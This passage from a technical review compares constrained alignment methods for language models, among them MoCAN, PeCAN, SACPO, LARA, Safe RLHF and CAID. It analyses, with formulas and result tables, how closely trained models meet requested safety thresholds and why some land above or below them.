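
These match the underlying scores up to a constant for each prompt, which cancels in a margin. The reference model's mean implied safety score is minus β times a KL divergence, so the predicted improvement at a given λ becomes

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\lambda}[\hat g] + \beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_g)$$

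The developer can estimate both terms from the probabilities that the three models assign to the reference model's responses. As in MoCAN, the developer then searches for λ, labels the pairs by r̂ + λĝ, and runs DPO once more. PeCAN therefore involves three training runs, unless the developer already has suitable helpful and safe models and knows the β used to train them.

Huang and colleagues do not report how well PeCAN satisfies its constraint, explaining that the method does not use reward and safety models. PeCAN's margin is measured in points on the implied score ĝ. Scoring the final responses with the Beaver cost model would measure improvement on a different learned scale, so a gap between the requested and measured improvement could come from the training, from disagreement between the two scales, or from both.

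The two scales appear to differ in quality. Scores are well calibrated if, for example, raters prefer the higher-scoring response 80% of the time when the score gap implies 80%. On the test set, the Beaver models' scores were better calibrated overall than the pre-aligned models' log-probabilities. Huang and colleagues suggest this partly explains why PeCAN did slightly worse than MoCAN when GPT-4-turbo judged both. In a poster on the same work, they conclude that PeCAN performs similarly to MoCAN if the pre-aligned models are accurate. None of this published evidence shows how closely PeCAN meets a requested margin.

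### SACPO: one objective after the other

Wachi, Tran and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization*, also avoid score models, but they train for helpfulness and safety in succession. Their method, SACPO, relies on the fact that the exponential of a sum is a product of exponentials. If π_r is the ideal policy for the reward alone, the tilted policy can be written as

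$$\pi_\lambda(y|x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}\,e^{\lambda g(x,y)/\beta} \;\propto\; \pi_r(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{g(x,y)}{\beta/\lambda}\right)$$

A developer can therefore align the model for helpfulness with a KL penalty of β, then use the result as the reference model and align it for safety with a penalty of β/λ. A larger λ weakens the penalty in the safety step, so the model moves further from that reference.

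In the earlier example with two responses, training for reward first and then for safety gives the same result as combining both scores from the start. Training for reward alone gave the safe response B a probability of 0.12, or odds of e⁻² relative to A. For a request of 0.5, the weight was 1.55, so the safety step multiplies these odds by e^(2 × 1.55). This brings the odds to about 3 to 1 and the probability of B to 0.75.

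Splitting the training lets a developer use different data or algorithms for each objective. Wachi and colleagues tried DPO and Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which learns from single responses marked desirable or undesirable. Starting from the same reproduced Alpaca model, they got good results with KTO for helpfulness followed by DPO for safety, but significantly worse results when they used KTO for the safety step.

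SACPO does not calculate λ from a requested margin. Wachi and colleagues fixed β, trained models at a wide range of β/λ values, and compared the results. They considered updating λ during training but rejected this because it requires repeated training and because evaluations of a language model are noisy.

A variant called P-SACPO reduces the number of training runs. It trains one model for helpfulness, realigns it with a λ chosen to be larger than necessary, and averages the parameters of the two models. In the experiments, this λ was 10 (β = 0.1, β/λ = 0.01), and mixing ratios of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 gave intermediate models without further training. Nothing guarantees that a mixture of parameters equals the tilted policy for some intermediate λ. Huang and colleagues also object that a λ set conservatively may not solve the original constrained problem.

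Wachi and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge to measure the models' win rates against the reference model, with 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial prompts for safety. Models from the better SACPO combinations beat Safe RLHF on both measures. The study has no requested margins to compare with realised ones, so we cannot tell from it how precisely SACPO meets a threshold.

It does test the ideal solution, though. In theory the order of the two steps makes no difference, because multiplication can be done in either order. In practice the two orders gave broadly comparable models, with noticeable gaps in some cases, especially when safety came first and β/λ was 0.01. Wachi and colleagues suggest that the model's limited capacity or incomplete optimisation by DPO may explain the gaps. Either cause would also make a model trained by MoCAN differ from its prediction.

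### LARA: applying the weight without retraining

One way to remove training error is to leave the model unchanged. In July 2026, Chittepu and colleagues proposed Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), which computes λ once and applies it while a frozen model generates responses. Its selection step, best-of-N sampling, keeps whichever of N responses has the highest reward minus λ times cost.

To find λ, Chittepu and colleagues generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 prompts, scored them with reward and cost models they had trained themselves, and ran a binary search. In case users' prompts differed from the calibration prompts, they chose λ cautiously by redrawing the calibration data at random 10,000 times, computing λ each time, and keeping the 97.5th percentile. All this took about two minutes. They also used N = 20 at deployment, and they advise against using fewer responses than in calibration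 because selection from a smaller set cannot move as far from the frozen model's usual behaviour.

The request in LARA is a budget, meaning an upper limit on the mean cost. The table gives the results for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Limit on mean cost | Realised mean cost | Distance below the limit | λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2.00 | −3.50 | 1.50 | 0 |
| −3.00 | −3.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| −3.50 | −3.64 | 0.14 | 0.066 |
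| −3.75 | −3.89 | 0.14 | 0.266 |
| −4.00 | −4.13 | 0.13 | 0.605 |
| −4.25 | −4.38 | 0.13 | 1.662 |
| −4.50 | −4.52 | 0.02 | 17.373 |
| −5.00 | none (infeasible) | | |

The realised cost met every feasible limit. In the first two rows the limit does not bind, so the large overshoot does not reduce helpfulness. In the next four rows the overshoot is small and almost constant, at 0.13 to 0.14.

The cautious choice of λ is a likely reason for that constant gap. Selection by reward alone gave a mean cost of −3.503, just within the limit of −3.50, yet calibration still set λ above zero. For the limit of −4.00, linear interpolation between neighbouring rows suggests that a λ of about 0.42 would have been enough, but LARA used 0.605. The gap narrows at −4.50 because there is little safety left to gain. Raising λ tenfold, from 1.662 to 17.373, lowers the mean cost by only 0.14.

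These misses look smaller than MoCAN's, but the two studies used different cost models, so their points are not directly comparable. Chittepu and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the table and do not state whether they measured the costs on the calibration prompts or on new ones. Reusing the calibration prompts would make close agreement easier to achieve. They report that the calibrated λ also satisfied the limit on the BeaverTails test set, both for Qwen-2.5-3B and for the larger Llama-3.1-8B.

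Meeting the budget on one cost model may not change another model's ratings. When Chittepu and colleagues scored responses to 1,024 test prompts with separate Beaver models, λ had the expected effect. Without a weight, the selected responses were highly harmful. Raising λ from the calibrated 0.6 to 2.0 made them less helpful but little safer. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness, however, were nearly the same in all three settings.

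Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge. GPT-4o-mini's ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the Beaver models, which suggests that it rated overall quality both times. It would then be poor at detecting a gain in one at the expense of the other. The result is also consistent with a simpler explanation, that part of the gain in cost score may not reflect responses another reader would call safer.

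LARA's link to the budget holds only when the system chooses between complete responses. Chittepu and colleagues also used λ to steer generation one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The correct adjustment to each token would depend on every way the response could continue, which is too much to compute, so λ is only a rule of thumb in this case. On the Beaver scores, these token-by-token methods were safer but less helpful than the unaligned reference model.

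The frozen model also limits what a developer can request. Chittepu and colleagues set the budget at −4 for Llama-3.2-3B but at 0.8 for Qwen-2.5-3B, because the Qwen reference model already had a higher mean cost. LARA avoids the 15 hours of training that MoCAN needed for each requested threshold, but it generates 20 responses to every user prompt and scores each one twice. Once trained, MoCAN's model generates one response per prompt and doesn't need the score models. LARA therefore uses less total compute when the requested threshold changes often or the model answers few prompts, while a trained model uses less as the number of prompts grows.

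## Does correcting the weight during training bring models closer?

A one-shot method sets the weight λ from a prediction about the ideal policy and never checks the model that training produces. Other methods measure the model's safety score during training and change λ when the score misses the requested threshold.

### The feedback rule

Let π_t be the model after round t of training and λ_t the weight used in that round. The developer samples responses from π_t, scores them and sets the next weight to

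$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\Big\{0,\; \lambda_t - \eta\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi_t}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}[g] - b\big)\Big\}$$

The inner bracket is the measured improvement minus the requested improvement. If the model falls short, the bracket is negative and λ rises, so the next round puts more weight on safety. If the model exceeds the request, λ falls, but never below zero. With a step size η of 0.1 and a request of 5, a measured improvement of 4 raises λ by 0.1.

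MoCAN searches for λ with the same formula, but its bracket contains the improvement predicted for the tilted policy. Using the trained model's measured improvement instead accounts for every error that training introduces. If λ then settles at a positive value, the bracket must be zero, so the trained model meets the request exactly on the prompts used for the measurement, even if it differs a lot from the tilted policy. However, λ may settle slowly or not at all, and each correction requires a new batch of responses.

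### Safe RLHF: changing the model and the weight together

Dai and colleagues trained their models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm. The language model generates responses to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score the responses. PPO then raises the probability of responses that scored better than expected, while limiting how much one update can change the language model. Training alternates between updating the language model and updating λ, so λ changes long before the language model has adapted to the previous value of λ.

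PPO maximises (r + λg)/(1 + λ) minus a KL penalty. Dividing by 1 + λ keeps the training signal at a similar size as λ grows. Dai and colleagues split the KL penalty evenly between the reward and the cost, so its strength relative to r + λg is β(1 + λ)/2, which grows with λ. The constrained problem keeps β fixed, so the two formulations agree only at λ = 1.

The rule for λ works on its logarithm:

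$$\ln\lambda_{k+1} = \ln\lambda_k + \alpha\,\lambda_k\,\big(\bar C_k + d\big)$$

Here α is a step size, C̄_k is a moving average of the costs of recent responses, and −d is the limit on the mean cost. The logarithm keeps λ positive but also makes small weights slow to change. Suppose α is 0.01, as in the first round of Safe RLHF, and the mean cost stays 10 points below the limit. One update then lowers λ by about 10% when λ is 1, but by only 1% when λ is 0.1.

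Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of training, each with newly trained reward and cost models. From the second round on, they added prompts that researchers had written to provoke harmful responses. The limit on the mean cost was 0 in the first round and −3 in the other two. After the third round, human labellers flagged 2.45% of the model's responses as harmful, down from 53.08% for the reference model.

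"Safe RLHF: Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback" also tested whether adjusting λ, the weight on cost, helps by training seven models with fixed weights from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as the judge, weights of 0.5 or less and 5 or more improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave more balanced improvements, but smaller ones than Safe RLHF. This supports the claim that an adjustable weight gives a better trade-off, but the comparison didn't measure how close the model came to its cost limit.

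Liu and colleagues later tested Beaver-v1, the published model from the first round, on 2,000 prompts from the BeaverTails test set. Its mean cost was −11.64, far lower than the limit of 0 required. Its mean reward was 0.39, compared with 4.26 for the model they trained to the same limit. However, their test prompts and sampling settings differed from those used to train Beaver-v1, so its mean cost during training may have been closer to 0.

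### Constrained RLHF: steering several scores to targets

In *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024) changed the weights during training for a different purpose. Training too hard on a learned score eventually makes responses worse, so they wanted each score to rise only until it stopped being useful.

They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the wording matched a reference reply, and the other measured whether the reply had the same intent, such as asking a question or giving information. As each score rose, a separate evaluation combining other measures of text quality and diversity first improved and then got worse. The scores at which it began to worsen depended on how the two varied together, so finding them for each score separately gave the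 wrong targets.

Moskovitz and colleagues then gave each score its own multiplier and updated the multipliers while training the model with PPO. They tried both inequality and equality constraints. With an inequality that sets a minimum, the multiplier can fall to zero once the score reaches its target, but the score may keep rising because training on the other scores also raises it. With an equality, the multiplier keeps pushing the score toward the target from either side. A requested safety margin is an inequality, so the constraint itself doesn't discourage overshoot, although extra safety usually lowers reward.

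They report that each score stayed within its useful range and that the separate evaluation improved. The targets were for text quality and the model was much smaller, so the result does not show how closely the same method would meet a safety threshold in a model with 7 billion parameters.

### Why simultaneous updates can oscillate

Both methods change λ while the model is still responding to its earlier values. If the model is unsafe, λ keeps rising until the mean cost comes down to the limit. By then λ is often too high, so the cost continues to drop below the limit. λ then falls until the model is unsafe again. A moving average of the cost can make these swings larger because it includes responses from older versions of the model.

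The earlier example with two responses, a helpful but unsafe A and a safe but useless B, shows when these swings die out. Let p be the probability of B and θ = log(p/(1 − p)) its log-odds. Each step moves θ up the slope of the Lagrangian with a step size of 1 and moves λ by the feedback rule:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + p(1-p)\big(2\lambda - 2 - \beta\theta\big), \qquad \lambda \leftarrow \lambda - \eta\big(2p - 1 - b\big)$$

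For a request of 0.5, the solution has p = 0.75. Unless η is tiny, small errors in θ and λ circle around this solution. Averaged over a cycle, each step multiplies their size by

$$\sqrt{1 - 0.1875\,(\beta - 0.75\,\eta)}$$

The swings shrink if the step size η is below 4β/3, where β is the strength of the KL penalty, and grow if it is above. With β = 0.1, that limit is about 0.13. Without a KL penalty (β = 0), the swings grow at every step size.

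If the developer instead trains the model fully before each correction, each correction multiplies the error in λ by 1 − 0.75η/β near the solution. For any η below 4β/3, this factor is between 0 and 1, so λ approaches the right value without overshooting it. But each correction then requires a full round of training.

Convergence proofs reflect the same problem. Moskovitz and colleagues explain that when the optimization problem is convex in the policy, simultaneous updates guarantee only that the average of all the policies converges, not that the final one does. To use that average, a developer would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random for each conversation. For more general policies, they cite a bound on the constraint violation that shrinks with the fourth root of the number of steps, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many steps.

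More recent theory gives stronger guarantees. *Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves global convergence for two algorithms that update the policy and λ from human preferences without fitting a reward model. The number of policy updates and preference queries they need grows only polynomially with the required accuracy. The proof rules out endless oscillation under its assumptions, but it doesn't show how far a real model will be from its threshold after a few rounds.

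Convergence also does not make the intermediate models safe, which matters if people rate their responses during training. *Provable Zeroth-Order Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore requires every model used during training to satisfy the safety limits, including the slightly altered copies used to collect feedback. It guarantees with high probability that none of them violates the limits.

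### Constrained DPO: train, measure, correct

Liu and colleagues replaced PPO with DPO and trained the model for a whole round before each correction to the weight λ. They scored all the response pairs in the training data once and stored the scores. In each round, they marked the response with the higher r + λg in each pair as preferred and ran DPO on the relabelled pairs. They then generated four responses to each of 1,000 training prompts and used the mean cost of those responses to update λ. λ started at 0.5, and the step size was 0.04.

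After up to 15 rounds, the algorithm keeps the model with the highest mean reward among those that meet the limit. The developer can therefore discard a model that is unsafe on average, even if λ is still fluctuating. But the selection uses the same noisy estimates of mean cost, so it can favour a model whose sampled responses happened to be safer than usual.

In the experiment, the weight λ settled near 0.4, and the best models came from rounds 8 and 9. The mean cost on the test prompts was −0.58, which corresponds to an improvement of 11.21, compared with the 10.63 requested.

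Sampling error could account for much of this small overshoot. Liu and colleagues generated five responses to each of 2,000 test prompts, and the costs had a spread of ±16.70. If that spread is a standard deviation and all the responses are independent, the 95% interval around the mean is ±0.33 points. If the five responses to a prompt always had equal costs, the interval would be ±0.73 points.

The miss of 0.58 is far smaller than Beaver-v1's 11.64, but the two models started from different reference models and used different training data. Liu and colleagues also tested only one limit, so we can't tell whether the method would stay this close at others.

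### CAID: starting from the one-shot weight

Zhang and colleagues tested such a range in 2025 with Constrained Alignment via Iterative Dualization (CAID), a multi-shot method. CAID starts from the λ that a one-shot method would use, so the feedback only has to correct the remaining error. Training then proceeds in four rounds:

1. Label pairs of responses by r + λg, as in MoCAN, and run DPO for one pass through the data. The loss always compares the model with the original reference model.
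2. Generate 64 responses from the updated model to each of 600 training prompts and score them.
3. Correct λ by the feedback rule and begin the next round.

There are three corrections, one between each round and the next. Each takes about 50 minutes, with 30 for generating the 38,400 responses and 20 for scoring them, so the three add 150 minutes. The four passes of DPO take about 160 minutes, the same as for the one-shot baseline. The full run takes about 6 hours, using five A6000 graphics processors for training and three for generation and scoring, and each new request needs another full run.

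Zhang and colleagues also prove limits on how far the final safety score can be from that of the ideal policy. The limits for both methods grow with the square root of the parametrisation gap, which measures how closely the network can represent an arbitrary policy. For the same λ, the limit for multi-shot training is at least twice as large as that for one-shot training. These are worst-case limits, so multi-shot training may still be more accurate, but the evidence for that has to come from experiments.

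### Realised improvement for seven requests

Zhang and colleagues trained one model with each method for every whole-number margin from 3 to 9. The table gives the improvements on the test prompts, with 95% intervals for safety. The intervals for helpfulness extend at most 0.25 points either way.

| Request b | Multi-shot safety | One-shot safety | Multi-shot miss | One-shot miss | Multi-shot helpfulness | One-shot helpfulness |
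|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 0.35 (0.02 to 0.68) | +0.47 | −2.65 | 9.27 | 7.33 |
| 4 | 3.47 (2.75 to 4.19) | 1.88 (1.53 to 2.22) | −0.53 | −2.13 | 9.27 | 7.48 |
| 5 | 5.76 (5.04 to 6.48) | 2.29 (1.94 to 2.63) | +0.76 | −2.72 | 9.77 | 7.25 |
| 6 | 6.15 (5.45 to 6.85) | 5.23 (4.87 to 5.60) | +0.15 | −0.77 | 8.85 | 8.43 |
| 7 | 7.14 (6.44 to 7.84) | 6.50 (6.10 to 6.89) | +0.14 | −0.51 | 8.63 | 6.93 |
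| 8 | 8.73 (8.06 to 9.40) | 9.29 (8.87 to 9.70) | +0.73 | +1.29 | 7.04 | 4.39 |
| 9 | 11.42 (10.97 to 11.87) | 9.57 (9.16 to 9.98) | +2.42 | +0.57 | 6.88 | 4.27 |

The average absolute difference from the requested threshold was 0.74 points for the multi-shot models and 1.52 for the one-shot models. The multi-shot models met the threshold in six of seven cases, and the one-shot models in two. Four of the multi-shot intervals contain the threshold, and none of the one-shot intervals do. But the multi-shot intervals are wider, and only two would contain the threshold if they were as narrow as the corresponding one-shot intervals.

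For the largest request, b = 9, multi-shot training was less accurate than one-shot training, overshooting by 2.42 points compared with 0.57. This contradicts Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that their method "aligns more closely with all given thresholds". On the other requests, multi-shot training missed by an average of 0.46 points and one-shot training by 1.67.

The multi-shot results for b = 3 and b = 4 are also identical to three decimal places, in both means and all four interval endpoints. Separate training runs with different requests would almost certainly differ somewhere, so either the same model was used for both requests or one row is an error. If we leave out both requests, multi-shot training still comes closer, with an average miss of 0.84 compared with 1.17 for the other method, but its advantage is much smaller than when they are included.

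Helpfulness improved more consistently. The multi-shot model was more helpful than the one-shot model at every requested threshold, by 0.4 to 2.7 points. This was true even at b = 9, where the multi-shot model overshot the threshold by a large margin and was also the safer of the two. The comparison does not isolate the effect of correcting λ, because the multi-shot models were also trained in separate rounds. Training a third set of models in four rounds with λ fixed would show how much of the improvement comes from the corrections.

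Zhang and colleagues also had GPT-4o-mini compare the responses, as a check that didn't rely on the Beaver scores. It tended to prefer the multi-shot models on both helpfulness and safety for most requests. On 100 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a set of adversarial requests, it rated the multi-shot model safer at every margin, including b = 8, where the Beaver cost model had rated the one-shot model safer on the ordinary test prompts.

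### The closer one-shot fit from 2024

The one-shot models in this table are much less accurate than those Huang and colleagues reported a year earlier, in 2024. Huang and colleagues' models missed the four requests between 3.4 and 5.4 by about 0.2 points on average, measured from the midpoints of their intervals. Zhang and colleagues' one-shot models missed requests of 3, 4 and 5 by an average of 2.5 points, always on the unsafe side. Their multi-shot models missed by 0.6.

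Multi-shot training did better than the one-shot baseline in the same 2025 study, but not better than the one-shot results from 2024. The two studies used the same test-bed and the same β, and three researchers worked on both. The 2024 study used three DPO passes and the 2025 study used four, but this alone does not establish why the results differed. How much a developer gains from correcting λ depends on which one-shot result is typical. If the 2024 result is typical, three corrections may add 150 minutes without bringing the model any closer to the requested safety threshold.

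### Two constraints at once

A developer may want to set several limits, each with its own weight. The feedback rule then corrects each weight according to its own shortfall, but the corrections interact. For the ideal policy, a small increase in the weight λ_j changes the mean of score g_i at the rate

$$\frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathrm{Cov}_{y\sim\pi_\lambda(\cdot|x)}\big(g_i(x,y),\,g_j(x,y)\big)\Big]$$

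For example, if funnier responses tend to be more harmful, raising the weight on humour makes the model more harmful, so the next correction must raise the weight on harmlessness too.

Zhang and colleagues tested CAID with limits on harmlessness and humour while maximising helpfulness. They fine-tuned a Llama-2 model with 7 billion parameters on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset of human preferences and used the result as the reference model. Training took three rounds instead of four. Small learned models supplied the scores, so the units below can't be compared with Beaver points. The table gives the mean improvements on 2,000 test prompts for all 14 pairs of requests.

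| Requested harmlessness | Requested humour | Realised harmlessness | Realised humour | Helpfulness improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 0.74 | 0.90 |
| 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.22 | 0.99 |
| 0.30 | 1.20 | 0.18 | 0.94 | 0.84 |
| 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.91 |
| 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.53 | 0.78 | 0.69 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.78 |
| 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
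| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| 0.70 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.60 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.28 |
| 0.95 | 0.55 | 1.03 | 0.58 | 0.27 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 | 1.21 | −0.02 |

On average, the models missed the requested improvement by 0.05 for harmlessness and 0.09 for humour, counting misses above and below the request alike. Seven of the 14 models met both requests under Zhang and colleagues' definition, which requires an improvement of at least b, although they describe the constraints as generally satisfied. The other seven missed nine limits in total. One of these seven is the model for (0.90, 0.60), whose humour improvement was 0.596 before rounding.

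In four of the nine cases, the 95% interval contains the requested value, so the shortfall may be due to chance. The other five cases come from the models trained for (0.20, 0.20), (0.30, 0.30) and (0.30, 1.20). The first of these reached only two-thirds of the requested harmlessness and a fifth of the requested humour.

The three models that clearly fell short had been given achievable requests. The model trained for (1.00, 1.00) improved harmlessness by 1.08 and humour by 1.21, enough to satisfy all 14 pairs of requests. However, it was no more helpful than the reference model, while the three that fell short improved helpfulness by 0.84 to 1.11.

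## Why do trained models land above or below the request?

The ideal policy never lands below the request, and it lands above only when the constraint does not bind. Any other miss must come from approximating this policy or measuring the result. The developer estimates λ from a limited number of responses, the network may be unable to represent the ideal policy, training may stop before reaching it, and the final test has chance error. These causes do not all shift the result in the same direction, so the pattern of published misses gives some evidence about which ones matter.

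### Estimating λ from too few responses

One-shot methods predict the improvement at each λ by reweighting responses already sampled from the reference model. The predicted safety score for a prompt therefore can't exceed that of the safest response in its sample, even if the reference model occasionally gives safer ones. At a large λ the prediction is too low, so the search raises λ further than necessary. A model trained accurately with that λ then overshoots the requested threshold.

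The earlier example, with an unsafe response A and a safe response B that the reference model gives equally often, shows how large the effect can be. The ideal policy's mean safety score there is tanh(λ − 1). Suppose the developer has many such prompts but samples only two responses to each. A quarter of the samples contain only A and a quarter contain only B, so reweighting changes nothing in them. Only the remaining half depend on λ, and the predicted mean is

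$$\tfrac14(-1) + \tfrac14(+1) + \tfrac12\tanh(\lambda-1) = \tfrac12\tanh(\lambda-1)$$

For a request of 0.4, the correct weight is 1.42, but the search returns 2.10. At a weight of 2.10, the ideal policy has a mean safety score of 0.8, twice the request. A request of 0.5 appears impossible to meet, although the true upper limit is 1. The apparent limit rises to 0.875 with four responses per prompt and to 0.992 with eight.

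The error reverses for requests below zero. Training for helpfulness alone would lower the mean safety score to −0.76 in this example, but the estimate from two responses per prompt is only −0.38. A developer who allows a fall of 0.4 would therefore conclude that no safety weight is needed, and the trained model would land below the request.

Huang and colleagues note that their estimate of the slope is biased because it is a ratio of two averages. With fewer than about 100 responses per prompt, they found that λ was too high, as expected from this bias, especially for large margins. They advise developers to worry more about the number of responses than the number of prompts. Plots by Zhang and colleagues also suggest that the number of responses matters more. For requests from 1 to 10, the λ axis runs from about 0.2 to 1.2 when they vary the number of prompts, but up to 7 when they vary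 the number of responses.

Statisticians call this kind of reweighting importance sampling. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved that in a fairly general setting the necessary and sufficient sample size is roughly the exponential of the KL divergence between the target distribution and the sampled one. By that rule, 64 responses to a prompt are enough only if the tilted policy's divergence from the reference model is at most about 4.2, and 128 responses raise that limit to about 4.9. Accuracy can improve slowly even when the sample is larger than the rule requires. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) derives an error term that shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as many samples.

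With β = 0.1, the tilted policy may lie far outside that range. When the combined scores in a sample differ by several points, nearly all the weight falls on the single best response, so the prediction is close to the result of picking the best of 128 responses. The true tilted policy can go much further, since at this β a five-point gain in combined score offsets the penalty for an increase in KL divergence of up to 50. The close agreement that Huang and colleagues found between predicted and realised improvements may therefore be partly due to two offsetting errors. The sample understates how far the ideal policy would move, and a few passes of DPO do not move the model that far. Nobody has tested this, but a developer could check whether the prediction keeps changing with thousands of responses per prompt.

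Zhang and colleagues used 64 responses per prompt, within the range where Huang and colleagues found λ too large. This may explain why the one-shot models in the 2025 study overshot requests of 8 and 9. It is an inference, since Zhang and colleagues do not report those models' weights and considered 64 responses enough for λ to converge. It also fits the results imperfectly, because the bias should grow with the request, but the overshoot fell from 1.29 points at 8 to 0.57 at 9.

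Multi-shot training is less exposed to this bias because it averages the scores of the trained model's own responses without reweighting them. The bias affects only the starting value of λ, but three corrections may be too few to remove a large initial error. This could have contributed to the multi-shot overshoot of 2.42 points at a request of 9.

### Policies that the network cannot represent

The ideal policy can assign any probability to any response, but a network with a fixed architecture can produce only some of these distributions. Zhang and colleagues measure this limitation with the parametrisation gap, ν. For any policy, some setting of the network's weights must come within ν of it on every prompt, both in the sum of absolute differences in probability and in the KL divergence from the reference model.

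They then limit the miss, meaning the absolute difference in mean safety score between the ideal policy and the best policy that the network can represent at the chosen λ. For one-shot training with a single constraint, the limit is

$$\text{miss} \;\le\; \sqrt{2L\,(M+\beta+M\lambda^*)\,\nu}$$

and for multi-shot training it is

$$\text{miss} \;\le\; 2\sqrt{\Big(L+\frac{L^2}{\mu}\Big)(M+\beta+M\lambda_p)\,\nu}$$

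Here L is an upper limit on how fast the predicted improvement rises with λ, and μ is that rate at λ*. M is the largest possible absolute value of either the reward or a response's excess over the requested safety level. The weight λ_p is best for the policies the network can represent, and may differ from λ*.

The square root appears because the Lagrangian is nearly flat around its maximum, so a policy's safety score can change a lot while the Lagrangian's value drops only a little. A gap of ν lowers the highest value the network can reach by at most (M + β + Mλ)ν. A policy that falls ε below the maximum can miss the requested threshold by up to √(2Lε), so reducing ν to a quarter only halves the limit on the miss.

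The formula gives a useful guarantee only if ν is tiny. For example, if M is 20, λ is 1, β is 0.1 and L is 7.4 points per unit of λ, ν must be below about 0.0004 to guarantee a one-shot miss of less than half a point. This value of L is the steepest rise between neighbouring rows in the MoCAN results. It is optimistic, because L must cover the steepest point at any λ.

Zhang and colleagues consider a small gap reasonable because large networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. But that argument is about the whole network. Both their team and Huang and colleagues trained only small LoRA adapters in their experiments, and neither team measured ν.

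The bounds also limit the size of a miss but not its direction. In the two-response example, a request of 0.5 has a weight of 1.55 and an ideal probability of 0.75 for the safe response B. If a network can represent only the probabilities 0.5 and 0.9 for B, the reward plus weighted safety minus KL penalty at this weight is 1.00 for 0.5 and 1.07 for 0.9. Training therefore produces 0.9, which gives a mean safety score of 0.8 and overshoots the request by 0.3. If the network can represent only 0.6 and 0.95, the values are 1.09 and 1.00, so training produces 0.6, which gives a mean safety score of 0.2 and undershoots by 0.3.

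Correcting λ cannot remove this kind of miss. As λ rises past 1.46, the mean safety score of the best choice for the network limited to 0.5 and 0.9 jumps from 0 to 0.8, and no value of λ produces a mean of 0.5. A real language model has far more policies available, so its jumps may be much smaller, but feedback still does not guarantee an exact result, for the same reason.

### Training that stops short

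Even if the network could represent the tilted policy, three or four passes of DPO over about 27,000 pairs might not be enough to reach it.

Training starts from the reference model, so stopping early should leave the improvement closer to zero. In the two-response example with a request of 0.5, a model that has covered half the distance to the ideal log-odds has a mean safety score of 0.27. Incompletely trained models should therefore land below positive requests and above negative ones, at least when safety changes steadily during training. In the MoCAN results, five of the eight interval midpoints are closer to zero than the prediction, including those for the three largest requests. The other three are further from zero, so the pattern is weak.

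The labels can also cause misses in either direction. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the better response a 99.3% chance of being preferred when its combined score is five points higher, and a 99.995% chance when it is ten points higher. With one random label per pair, the two cases look almost identical, so DPO learns which response is better but little about how much better. If DPO fits these nearly certain labels too closely, it can push the model further from the reference model than the scores justify.

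The choice of comparison pairs also affects how safe the trained model is. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) shows that when no setting of the network's weights reproduces the reward exactly, the result of DPO depends on how often each pair occurs in the data. DPO fits the common comparisons better by fitting the rare ones worse. It can reverse a preference or leave the average reward lower than the base model's, which exact two-stage RLHF never does. In constrained alignment, the combined score r + λg replaces the reward, so training on two datasets with the same λ can produce different levels of safety, neither of which has to match the request.

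Zhang and colleagues extend their bound to imperfect training. If each round ends within ε of the highest Lagrangian value the network can reach, the expression under the square root in the multi-shot limit gains the term

$$\frac{2}{\mu}\left(\frac{\eta S^2}{2}+\varepsilon\right)$$

where η is the step size for λ and S² is a limit on the mean squared size of the estimated slope. A smaller step therefore tightens the limit, although it also makes λ slower to correct. This result has two restrictions that matter in practice. It concerns the best λ found over a long run, while the experiments made three corrections. It also describes the policy that perfect training would produce at that λ, so the error in the final round of training can add a further miss.

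### Changes between calibration and testing

The developer sets λ using training prompts and measures the improvement on test prompts. Both studies drew their training and test prompts from the same dataset, so large systematic differences between them are unlikely. Real users may ask more or fewer dangerous questions, which can shift the improvement in either direction.

The way the model generates text also affects the measurement. Both studies report a temperature of 1.0, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a top-p value of 0.9, which restricts each choice to the most likely tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. The responses therefore come from a truncated version of the policy in the equations, and some rare responses never appear. Part of this effect may cancel because the margin compares two models, but a developer who deploys the model with other settings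 may still see a different improvement. Because the two studies report the same settings, including a maximum length of 512 tokens, decoding is unlikely to explain the difference between their one-shot results.

Sampling noise is equally likely to push a result up or down. The 95% intervals in the 2025 study extend 0.33 to 0.42 points either way for the one-shot models and 0.45 to 0.72 points for the multi-shot models. Noise this large could account for most of the multi-shot misses, but not for the one-shot shortfall of 2.7 points at a request of 5. Neither study repeated a training run with the same request to measure the variation between runs.

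### The undershoot at small requests

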